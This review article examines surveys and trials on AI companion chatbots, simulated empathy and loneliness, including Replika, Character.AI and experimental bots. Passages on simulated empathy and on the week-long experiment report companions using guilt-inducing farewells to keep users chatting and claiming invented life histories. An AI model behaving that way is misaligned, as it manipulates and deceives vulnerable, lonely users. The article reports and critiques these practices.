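# AI companion chatbots, simulated empathy and loneliness: what studies of users have found

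## Companion chatbots, loneliness and how the two are studied

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products are sold for this purpose. A Replika user creates a single character and may keep up a relationship with it for years, while Character.AI offers a large library of personas, many written by other users. Both use a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. The model is given a description of the character and, often, stored notes about the user. Much of the research on these products is about whether talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness and whether time with the chatbot replaces time with people.

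### Companions and general-purpose assistants

Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, reserve the term "companion" for systems designed primarily for a continuing relationship with the user. This rule excludes ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which are general-purpose assistants built for many tasks, although some people also turn to them for company. The rule is harder to apply to users than to products, because people can use an assistant much as others use Replika. An assistant can carry over facts from earlier conversations, take on a name and personality at the user's request, and answer a sad message with sympathy.

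Most people who use AI for companionship seem to use general-purpose chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,026 UK adults how often in the past year they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. The survey preceded a trial that varied how warm and personal a chatbot was. It found that 33% had used AI in this way, 8% weekly and 4% daily. The majority, 68%, used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT for it, while 5% had used a dedicated companion product. Studies that recruit only from companion apps therefore miss most of this use, while studies of ChatGPT users include many people who use it only for practical tasks.

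### How many people do this

Figures for American adults range from 4% to 35%, and much of the spread comes from the wording of the question. The lowest figure, from February 2026, appears in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew asked adults whether they ever use AI chatbots for each of a list of purposes; 10% chose "emotional support or advice" and 4% chose "companionship". Among adults under 30, the shares were 20% and 7%, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), compared with 2% and 1% among those over 65.

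Three months later, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". It counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including "to amuse or entertain themselves". The survey's full tables (Rainie and Husser, 2026) show that 66% of the people who qualified had used AI for entertainment, compared with 20% who had used it when they felt lonely and 9% who had used it for romantic chat. The 20% who used it when lonely make up a little over 5% of all adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. Of everyone who qualified, 54% mostly used ChatGPT and 1% mostly used Character.AI.

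In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults from the same month, 35% answered yes to "Have you ever used AI companion apps?" That is hard to reconcile with the Elon tables, where only 8% of the "companion users" had opened Character.AI in the previous six months. Many of Verasight's respondents probably had ChatGPT in mind.

The best-known figure for teenagers has a similar problem. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reported that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so a few times a month or more. Respondents first read a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", with a note that ChatGPT or Claude could count if used as companions. Klein (2025), in *One-Third of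 Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, reported that Robb himself later wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots. There is some reason to think so, because when McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 teenagers for Pew a few months later, only 64% used chatbots at all.

The two surveys of American teenagers agree fairly well on narrower questions. McClain and colleagues found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. In Robb and Mann's sample, 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support, and 9% as a friend or best friend. Common Sense Media (2026) asked a looser question and again got a higher figure. In its survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, over a third of those who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it.

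### Simulated empathy

Simulated empathy is language that expresses understanding and care, whether or not the chatbot has either. If a user writes that a close friend has ignored three messages, the chatbot typically names the feeling ("that sounds hurtful"), restates the situation and assures the user that anyone would be upset. If the product keeps notes on past conversations, the chatbot may also mention the birthday that the same friend forgot last month. A companion persona may add that it has been worrying about the user all day.

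Fabes and colleagues list five elements that make people feel understood: naming, restating, validating, remembering, and matching the user's tone and vocabulary. None of these requires the chatbot to feel anything. The word choice, hedging and abruptness of a typed message offer many clues to the user's mood, and the model has learned from its training text which responses tend to accompany such clues.

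In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sorted the phrases in supportive replies to Reddit posts into ten "tactics" and compared how often six models and human writers used them. Depending on the model, 95% to 100% of replies restated what the person had said, and 89% to 96% offered validation. In the first of the paper's two studies, the three models tested never claimed personal experience, while 17% of the human replies did. Among ordinary Reddit commenters in the second study, the share was 68%. Companion products do make such claims. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions with invented life histories that resembled their own.

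People disagree about whether it matters that a chatbot's empathy is simulated. One objection is that it deceives users. Among humans, showing an emotion one does not have can count as manipulative, and the theorist Sherry Turkle has strongly opposed machines with an emotional façade, as *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) recounts. This objection is weaker when users know the empathy is simulated. Nearly all the people interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) regarded chatbot empathy as a programmed imitation, and one of them explained that you "kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in it because that is more comforting. In the Elon University survey, however, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being.

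The objection that a chatbot cannot reciprocate still applies when the user is fully informed. Fabes and colleagues point out that a relationship changes the person, while the model's trained parameters normally stay the same and only the stored text about the user grows. Between messages, nothing on the chatbot's side is waiting for the user. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that sympathy serves as evidence about a relationship. When a friend takes trouble over someone's bad news, that person learns something about how close the two are and whether the friend will be there later. They learn much less from sympathy that takes no effort to produce.

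Defenders reply that feeling heard is valuable even when the listener is a machine, particularly where human sympathy is scarce. People get tired, and they are kinder to those they already love. The psychologist Desmond Ong notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that a chatbot will answer at two in the morning and stay for as long as he needs. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people rated AI-written replies as more empathic than human ones, though the ratings fell when readers believed that an AI had written the text. People also preferred human empathy, even when they had to wait for it.

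The size of that penalty is uncertain. In the first of two experiments in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated relationship advice on a five-point scale. AI-written advice averaged 4.02 for satisfaction and human advice 3.58, and whom the researchers named as the writer made no significant difference. The AI texts had no advantage on one item, whether the writer seemed to share the reader's emotions. These findings come from people who scored a text once, for a small payment. They support the defenders' premise that simulated empathy can come across as real, but they don't show whether a lonely person is better off after months of it.

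Warmth also differs from emotional manipulation, an emotional appeal meant to override what the user has just said they want. If someone types that they are going to bed, "Sleep well, I enjoyed this" is warm, while "You're leaving already? I'll be all alone" is manipulative because it works against that wish. An interviewee in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had decided to delete her companion once her exam was over because she no longer needed its support, and recalled that the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". A message can be affectionate or untrue without being manipulative in this sense.

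### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Social isolation means having few contacts or spending little time with other people. A widower who sees his daughter once a month may be isolated but content, while a student in a crowded dormitory may be lonely. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a UK study of around 4,500 people who were isolated, lonely or both. Only about 9% were both, and most felt lonely with no obvious lack of contacts.

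Loneliness, unlike the number of contacts someone has, can't be observed from outside, so researchers have to ask people about it. They usually use the UCLA Loneliness Scale, named after the University of California, Los Angeles. Respondents mark how often statements such as "I have nobody to talk to" and "I cannot tolerate being so alone" apply to them. The full scale has 20 items, but Kirk and colleagues used a version with eight. If each answer is scored from one to four points, an eight-item version gives a total between 8 and 32, with higher totals indicating greater loneliness.

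To measure isolation, they used the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale. It asks how many relatives respondents see or hear from at least once a month, how many they could talk to about private matters, and how many they feel close enough to call on for help. It then asks the same questions about friends. Each answer scores from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more), so a low total means isolation. Other surveys use fewer questions. Rainie and Husser asked how many close relationships people had and whether they agreed that "I often go several days without much social interaction".

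The loneliness and network scales overlap more than their definitions do, because network questions about feeling close to relatives also measure a feeling. In Kirk and colleagues' data, the loneliness and network items largely went together, and the researchers combined them into one score for "social health". A combined score cannot show whether someone's feelings or their contacts changed.

### Displacement or supplement

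Displacement occurs when time spent with a chatbot replaces time or effort spent on people. A chatbot is easier company than a person because it is always available and never needs comforting in return. Fabes and colleagues worry that users who believe their companion is invested in them will put less into human relationships, which take more effort and are less consistent. Displacement could do harm even if the conversations themselves did not. Kirk and colleagues suggest that heavy use may do harm by crowding out healthier activities.

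The rival hypothesis is that chatbots supplement human contact, or prepare people for it. One respondent to the Elon University survey lived in isolation because of poor health and relied on AI for social needs, so there may have been little human contact for the chatbot to displace. A shy teenager might rehearse an apology with a chatbot before making it. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of the teenagers who used companions said they had used a social skill in real life that they had practiced with a companion, most often how to start a conversation, and 80% said they spent more time with friends than with companions. These answers fit the supplement hypothesis but don't really test it, because a teenager can spend more time with friends than with a companion and still see her friends less than she did a year ago.

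Both hypotheses could be true, each for different people. To tell the hypotheses apart, a study has to measure contact with other people as well as loneliness, since someone may well feel less lonely while seeing fewer friends.

### What each kind of study can show

A one-time survey can show how common something is and which experiences or behaviors tend to occur together. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, for instance, children who used AI daily or weekly were more likely to report feeling lonely than children who used it rarely or never. AI use may have made them lonely, they may have been lonely first and looked for something to talk to, or something else, such as a move to a new school, may have led to both. A single round of answers cannot show which explanation is right.

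A panel survey questions the same people several times, which helps researchers work out which change came first. They can check whether people who were lonelier in January used chatbots more by June, allowing for how much they already used them in January, and then run the same check in the other direction. But a panel cannot rule out an outside cause that arises between surveys. A break-up in March may raise both loneliness and chatbot use, and it will then look as though one had led to the other.

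A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so large groups start out similar in things like shyness or recent divorce, and researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a French trial of 12,365 adults. Half held personal conversations with chatbots over 28 days while the rest went about their normal lives, and the researchers compared the groups on measures including loneliness and meals eaten alone. Results depend heavily on the comparison, since chatting with a bot may help more than doing nothing but less than phoning a friend. Participants also chat because a researcher has asked them to, which may not feel the same as choosing to open Replika themselves.

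Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points on the eight-item loneliness scale, which runs from 8 to 32. A trial effect of 0.10 then means that the chatbot group ended up half a point lonelier, on average, than the comparison group. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the chatbot group would be lonelier about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The gap between AI and human advice in Festor and colleagues' experiment was about four times as large, at 0.41.

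In a survey, a standardised coefficient of 0.10 usually means that people who differ by one standard deviation in chatbot use differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in loneliness, after adjusting for factors such as age and income. Chatbot use may not be the cause of this difference between people. If the margin of error around 0.10 runs from −0.02 to 0.22, the result is compatible with no relationship and with one about twice as strong. An average also reveals little about individuals. Average loneliness rises by half a point if everyone becomes half a point lonelier, or if one person in twenty becomes ten points lonelier and the rest stay the same.

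## Experiments that found short-term relief from loneliness

The best-known evidence that a companion chatbot can relieve loneliness comes from a team led by Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School. In 2022 he was working on a business-school case study of Replika when the company's investors told him that the app made its users less lonely, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. His team then built its own companion to test the idea. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a working paper, reported six studies, and the 2026 version in the *Journal of Consumer Research* reported five.

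### What users write in reviews

The team collected about 47,000 App Store reviews of ChatGPT and five companion apps, and trained a language model to flag those that mentioned loneliness. It flagged 19.5% of Replika's reviews, between 1.4% and 5.4% of the other companion apps' reviews, and 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness gave the app 4.73 stars on average, compared with 3.96 for the rest, and such reviews also gave higher average ratings for every other app. The working paper also covered 3,201 conversations on Cleverbot, an older companion app. In 4.9% of them, users said outright that they were lonely. The typical conversation that touched on loneliness lasted 23 minutes rather than 10.

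Some people use these apps for company, and some of them believe they have found it. But reviews don't show whether the apps work, because someone whom Replika made lonelier may have deleted it without writing one, and lonely people may give higher ratings. De Freitas and colleagues concede the second point and quote a Cleverbot user who wrote, "It's only fun for lonely people but it's fun".

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or YouTube

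In April 2023 the team recruited 601 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for money, and paid them $3 each. Some spent 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, a companion the team built on GPT-3, the predecessor to ChatGPT. Others chatted with another participant, watched YouTube, or did nothing, with no devices, people or pets. A fifth group chatted with Jessie after the researchers told them she was a person. Immediately before and after, everyone filled in a three-item version of the UCLA scale, which has statements such as "I feel left out" and was scored out of 100.

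| What people did for 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatted with the companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatted with the companion, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatted with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watched YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Did nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

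De Freitas and colleagues found that loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation after a chat with the companion, almost the same as after a chat with a person. The drop after watching YouTube was small enough that it could have been chance. They concluded that a companion relieves loneliness about as well as a person, and better than YouTube.

There are too few data to be sure of either conclusion. With around 50 people in each group, the paper's statistics imply a margin of error of nearly 7 points around the difference between the companion and the person, which is as large as the drops in loneliness. A person might help twice as much as the companion, or half as much. The companion beat YouTube by 3.7 points, with a margin of nearly 5, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that the companion was better. The companion clearly beat doing nothing, but that is a weak comparison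 because sitting alone with their thoughts made people lonelier.

The groups were small partly because the team excluded 305 people for failing a comprehension check. Most failed because of a confusing question about the order of the tasks, and the results held when the team included them. The exclusions from the group meant to think Jessie was human are a bigger problem. Only 37% believed it, and the team analyzed only those people. People who mistake a chatbot for a person may differ from those who don't, so random assignment no longer makes this group comparable with the others.

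The human partner was also a very weak form of human company, an anonymous worker on the same website whom the participant had no reason to expect to meet again. A friend would know the history behind a bad day and might suggest meeting up. Even a stranger may do better over a longer period, as in the two-week student trial described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

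Before the session, participants also predicted how lonely and how connected they would feel afterwards. On a combined scale, where higher means lonelier, those about to chat with the companion expected 43.6 but scored 34.5. Those about to chat with a person made no significant error. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people who underestimate companions may never try one. But people about to use YouTube overestimated how lonely they would feel by nearly as much (they expected 45.1 and scored 36.8), so the error may have little to do with AI.

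A later experiment in the same paper gives the idea only weak support. The 246 participants imagined using the companion daily for a week and predicted that their loneliness would drop by an average of 4.4 points per session, while actual users averaged a drop of 5.9. The difference was significant when the team pooled all the ratings, but not in the model that accounted for each person answering seven times.

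### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues think the companion relieves loneliness by making people feel heard, which means feeling that someone has understood them and received what they said with attention, empathy and respect. They also tested whether competence could explain the effect, since a chatbot that answers promptly and keeps track of the conversation might be good company whether or not it seems to care.

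In May 2024, 1,381 people chatted for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots. All three ran on GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions. One, named Jessie, was caring and friendly. Another, a plain assistant, would help with any topic, but in formal, task-focused language and without emotional responses. The third declined everything except unit conversion, basic arithmetic and grammar.

Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the plain assistant, and did not change significantly with the limited chatbot. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with Jessie, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the limited chatbot. The competence ratings were much closer together, at 82, 69 and 51, so most people found the assistant reasonably capable even though they did not feel it had listened to them.

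The team then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the relief came through each perception. This method multiplies two numbers: how far two chatbots differed on a perception, and how much extra relief went with each point of that perception once the analysis had allowed for the other perception and for which chatbot people used. Jessie led the assistant by 46 points on feeling heard, and each point went with about 0.13 points of relief, which gives roughly 6 points. The same arithmetic gives about 1 point for competence. (The paper's text has 2.7, apparently because two figures changed places, but feeling heard comes out well ahead either way.)

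This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the chatbots, because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot but not to how heard they felt. Someone who enjoyed the chat for another reason, perhaps because Jessie was funny, might well have reported less loneliness and also rated Jessie as a better listener. One of the items for feeling heard, "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", also nearly measures whether Jessie had followed its instructions.

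The experiment shows that a caring chatbot relieved loneliness more than a deliberately cold one. The cold chatbot was probably much colder than the ChatGPT that people use at home. For example, while it composed a reply, the screen read "Processing your request, please wait". The result therefore doesn't show that a companion app is better for lonely people than a general-purpose assistant.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The aim would have been easy to guess, because the researchers asked people how lonely they were both before and after they talked to a sympathetic chatbot. In a further experiment with 713 people, the team left out the first round of questions, and loneliness after the chat averaged 25.6 with Jessie and 36.9 with the limited chatbot. The opening questions had therefore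 not created the effect. But participants could still have guessed the aim when they were asked about loneliness after 15 minutes with a kind chatbot.

The limited chatbot refused to talk about nearly everything, but annoyance at this seems unlikely to have inflated the gap, because the people who used it in the three-chatbot experiment were hardly any lonelier afterwards (37.1, up from 36.6).

The journal version adds that self-disclosure and distraction alone do not explain the benefit. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's summary of a talk by De Freitas, the companion also did better than journaling, in which people disclose things but nobody responds, and lonelier people benefited more. Some of the difference between lonelier and less lonely people may be a statistical artefact. People who score unusually high on one questionnaire tend to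 score closer to their own average on the next, whatever they do in between, and people who start near zero can't fall much further.

In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), an experiment on support in response to verbal harassment, people felt more heard, by 0.8 standard deviations, after AI-written replies than after replies from human experts. They also felt better able to cope. This supports the first step of the explanation that chatbots reduce loneliness by making people feel heard, but the experiment didn't test whether feeling heard makes people less lonely.

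The other is *AI companions and loneliness* (2026), a paper in *Psychology & Marketing* by Varqa Shamsi Bahar of Durham University and colleagues, which ResponseSource summarises in *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*. Across five studies with 1,447 people in the UK and the US, seeing a companion as attentive, non-judgmental and responsive, which the researchers call "synthetic mindfulness", was associated with a stronger sense of belonging and higher self-esteem. These in turn were associated with less loneliness.

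Self-esteem adds to the explanation, since feeling worth someone's attention is different from feeling understood. The link with belonging is less informative, because feeling connected and accepted is almost the definition of not being lonely. These are also only associations, and cause and effect could be reversed. People who think well of themselves may be more likely to see a chatbot, or anyone else, as attentive.

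### A week of daily sessions

Relief right after a chat might fade by the evening, so the team also tested repeated use. In April 2024, participants chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes a day for seven days, while a control group only answered the daily loneliness questions. Jessie now ran on GPT-4, stored a short summary of information about each user, and sent a message when a user had been silent for two minutes. Participants who completed all seven days received a $15 bonus. The main analysis covered the 314 companion users and 362 controls who finished the week. More people dropped out of the companion group (23%, compared with 14%), but including the dropouts gave similar results.

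Averaged over the week, loneliness was 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each of the other six. This is good evidence that the momentary effect can be repeated, because if the novelty of talking to a chatbot alone had caused the drop, it should have faded by the end of the week.

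If the chatbot gave lasting relief, companion users would start later sessions less lonely than they would have been without it. Their loneliness fell by 0.9 points a day, but the control group's fell by 1.4 points a day with no chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a daily questionnaire about loneliness may itself have felt caring. On days 2, 3 and 5, the control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1, so the companion users' average of 36.6 before their sessions was not unusually low.

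The paper reports that companion users were less lonely than the control group, but that comparison uses the scores they gave right after chatting, and the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days. Judging by these averages, the relief lasted at least a few minutes and had worn off by the next day's session.

The researchers have come to describe the relief as short-term. The working paper's abstract said the companion reduced loneliness "over the course of a week", while the journal abstract refers to "momentary reductions". In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) writes that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions" and calls the relief acute rather than durable.

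His To Vima article for general readers, *Can AI make us less lonely?*, is easier to misread. It gives "an average reduction of 16 percentage points over the course of the week", which sounds as if people were much less lonely at the end of the week than at the start. The figure matches the average drop within a single session, 5.9 points, as a percentage of the pre-session score.

A drop of six points may still be worth having for someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone. Bahar sees companions as most useful for loneliness with a passing cause, such as a move to a new town, and thinks their role should be temporary. The week-long experiment does not show whether people would use them that way. It also did not measure how much time participants spent with other people, so it does not show whether companions displace human contact. The researchers fixed its sessions at 15 minutes,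 whereas Replika users have to decide when to stop, and some companion apps try to make users feel guilty when they try to leave, as De Freitas notes.

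## Trials lasting weeks or months that compared a chatbot with people or other activities

The short-term experiments measured loneliness minutes after a pleasant chat. To find out whether regular use makes people less lonely in general, researchers have to follow them for weeks and compare the chatbot with something else they could have done with the time.

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and four colleagues compared a chatbot with a human texting partner in a trial of 296 first-semester students, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026. They chose new students because starting university abruptly separates people from their old friends and family. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one daily activity for two weeks: texting a first-year student they didn't know, chatting with an AI friend called Sam, or writing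 one sentence about their day.

### A fellow student, a chatbot or one sentence a day

The chatbot, Sam, was supposed to be an ideal friend. Li explained to Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that the team based its design on research into what makes friends supportive. They instructed Sam to listen actively, validate the student's feelings, ask follow-up questions and respond encouragingly to good news. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and chatted on Discord, an app that students already used. It used emojis and wrote like another first-year student. De Freitas has questioned whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. According to Li, it did. Computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania built a memory for it, so that it could, for example, bring up a barbecue the student had mentioned days before.

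The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and on day 15. The team left the chat rooms open for another week to see who would keep chatting unprompted. Li gave Hepburn those figures. The changes in loneliness come from 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, which rounds the sample to 300.

| Daily activity for two weeks | Change in loneliness | Carried on afterwards |
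|---|---|---|
| Texting a fellow student | about −9% | 33% |
| Chatting with Sam | about −2% | 14% |
| Writing one sentence | about −2% | 3% |

Students who texted each other ended up significantly less lonely than those who kept the journal, but students who chatted with Sam did not. Showing that the fellow student reduced loneliness more than the chatbot requires comparing those two groups directly, because one result can be statistically significant and another not even when the difference between them could be due to chance. The gap of seven percentage points favors the fellow student, but with roughly 100 people in each group its true size is uncertain. Li's (2025) thesis on the same trial is titled *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*. The journal article turned that title into a question, and its abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger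 Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, has the more cautious wording that texting a peer "may be more effective".

*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with the chatbot, Sam, than after writing in the journal, and that texting a person brought a similar improvement. But only the students who texted a person also felt more positive and less isolated. Li compares the chatbot to a painkiller, which treats the symptom for a while. This comparison fits the short-term experiments well.

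The researchers used a GPT model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam's messages scored higher for empathy and engagement than those of the human partners, so a lack of simulated empathy doesn't seem to have been the problem. But the students showed much less empathy toward Sam than toward each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, because being useful to somebody makes them feel that they matter.

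The trial didn't test this, though it may be right. The researchers did not vary how much support students gave, and the human partners differed from Sam in many other ways. They were going through the same first term, so a homesick student could hear "me too" from someone who meant it. The pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, as both De Freitas and Petrova point out, while Sam's users had no such introduction.

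### Replika and word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They randomly assigned them to chat with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or to play solitary *New York Times* word games (Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword). Both groups spent at least ten minutes a day on this for 21 days.

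Word games are a sensible control because, like a Replika chat, they involve typing alone on a phone or computer, offer something new every day and come with small rewards and requests to subscribe. If the Replika group had done better, the most likely reason would have been the conversation rather than the routine of opening an app. The researchers checked participation through time-stamped screenshots and paid bonuses of up to $10 a week. Participants completed their task on 6.6 days a week on average. Of the 155 who finished, 78 had used Replika and 77 had played the games.

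The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering things like satisfaction with friendships and a sense of belonging), or in how helpful or harmful people thought their task had been for their relationships. With groups of this size, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about ±0.3 standard deviations. This is a little more than the drop in loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues found after one chat, so the trial makes a large benefit or harm unlikely but could easily have missed a small one.

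The groups did differ in one way. After one week and again after two, Replika users agreed more strongly than word-game players with statements such as "I want or need company right now", averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5. By day 21 the groups no longer differed significantly. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a stronger desire to connect with other people. If they are right, the chatbot may have prompted people to seek company, as the supplement hypothesis predicts. But people might agree with these statements simply because they lack company, and the company they have in mind need not be human. The study also compared the groups on five measures at several points in time, so a difference or two could have arisen by chance.

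Guingrich and Graziano's main argument is that a chatbot's effects vary with how humanlike people find it, which averages don't show. They asked participants whether Replika could feel things such as pain and love, whether it was conscious, whether it could plan and how lifelike it seemed. The other group answered the same questions about the word games. People who had wanted company more on the first day saw Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), but people who had been lonelier did not. Those who saw it as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their social life and their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52). In a mediation analysis, seeing Replika as humanlike accounted for 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting an effect.

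According to the paper's abstract, this finding "may be cause for concern". Yet the people who saw Replika as more humanlike mostly reported that it had helped their relationships. These were their own opinions of Replika's effect, and someone who believes that Replika understands them will probably also believe that it has been good for them. On the social health scale, whose questions covered their lives without mentioning the chatbot, seeing Replika as humanlike made no significant difference.

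The answers about the word games give another reason for doubt. People who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported larger effects on their relationships, and in the mediation analysis this link was about as strong for the games (0.31) as for Replika (0.30). Wordle is unlikely to have changed anyone's friendships by seeming conscious. More likely, some people give stronger answers than others to any question. Replika did differ from the games in the first step of the analysis, the link between wanting company and seeing the chatbot as humanlike.

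Four weeks after the trial, 65 people in each group answered a follow-up survey. Of these, 14 were still using Replika or had continued for a while, compared with 40 for the word games. So Replika wasn't especially habit-forming for ordinary adults. However, the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may respond quite differently.

### Five months of Replika for very lonely students

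Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo got much more favorable results in China, as Hedrih (2025) describes in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. They randomly divided 120 college students with severe loneliness into two groups. One group followed a detailed plan for using Replika, in which they regularly told it how they were feeling, had long personal conversations with it, completed psychological assessments it provided and got help with their studies. The other group had the colleges' ordinary support, including mental health events, counseling rooms and online counseling, and the researchers encouraged teachers to talk to these students more and pay attention to their needs.

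Both groups started out about equally lonely. After one, three and five months, the Replika group was significantly less lonely. It also had less social anxiety, more confidence in social situations and more resilience.

This result deserves some weight because the trial lasted far longer than the others, its participants were the kind of people a companion is supposed to help, and the control group had access to real support. Participants were also randomly assigned, so any natural drift back toward average loneliness should affect both groups equally.

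The two groups may have differed in more than the chatbot. One had a detailed plan to follow, while the other had access to a counseling room that many students may never have used. If few of them went, the trial compared a structured program with very little. The plan might have worked about as well with a diary or a volunteer on the phone. Hedrih adds that the students probably knew which group the researchers expected to improve, which may have influenced their answers.

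Hedrih's account doesn't give the size of the difference or the number of students who dropped out. If students who didn't benefit from Replika stopped answering the surveys during the five months, the remaining students' answers would make it look more effective than it was.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, also found a benefit, though a much smaller one. They randomly gave some of 486 students at three American colleges an app called Flourish and put the rest on a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, talks to users about their mood and suggests activities, such as writing in a journal or paying someone a compliment. Over six weeks, loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among the students with the app (the standardized coefficient was 0.03). These students also felt a stronger sense of belonging at their college. Depression, anxiety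 and stress did not change significantly.

About 74% of the app group and 70% of the control group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout is not an obvious explanation for the result. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares in it. The app is also a strange test of companionship because it keeps directing users back to other people. Cachia and colleagues suspect that this is partly why it worked. If they are right, the trial is better evidence about the value of prompting users to thank a friend than about the value of a chatbot's companionship.

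### What the chatbot is up against

The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement. Without one, almost any chatbot can look effective. UNIST, a South Korean university, announced that a chatbot called Iruda 2.0 had relieved loneliness in 176 people who talked to it more than three times a week for four weeks. Their loneliness scores dropped by 15% on average, compared with 9% among Li's texting students. But everyone in the UNIST study used the chatbot, and loneliness often falls without one. It fell among students on the waiting list for Flourish and among people who only answered De Freitas and colleagues' daily questions.

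Percentage changes are hard to compare across studies. Guingrich and Graziano scored each of the 20 answers on the UCLA scale from 0 to 3, while other researchers score them from 1 to 4, which adds 20 points to everyone's total. The same four-point improvement could be a 20% drop on the first version, from 20 to 16, and a 10% drop on the second, from 40 to 36.

The comparison group's activity determines what a trial can show. Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list shows whether adding one to someone's life helps, but the benefit may come from having a routine or feeling that somebody is taking an interest. Using word games or a journal as the comparison partly controls for these effects. A human partner is the hardest test, and the relevant one for many people, who want to know whether a chatbot can stand in for a friend. The chatbots did better than a waiting list or ordinary college support,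 about as well as word games or a journal, and apparently worse than a fellow student. These results are consistent with a small benefit that has little to do with companionship.

The Replika trial in China fits this pattern less easily, because its control group was supposed to receive help. Perhaps companions do more for very lonely people. Most of Li's students were not particularly lonely initially, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on that trial, told UBC that a companion might be valuable to more isolated people, such as the elderly. But Li's students were lonely enough for texting each other to make a difference, so their low initial loneliness can't fully explain why Sam made so little difference. The other trials offer no clear support for the idea either. Cachia and colleagues found no significant evidence that students' initial mental health affected how well the app worked.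 In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the 31 Replika users with poorer mental health, lower self-esteem and more loneliness did not report a greater effect on their social lives than the other 47. But that group was small, and perhaps few of its members were as lonely as the students in China.

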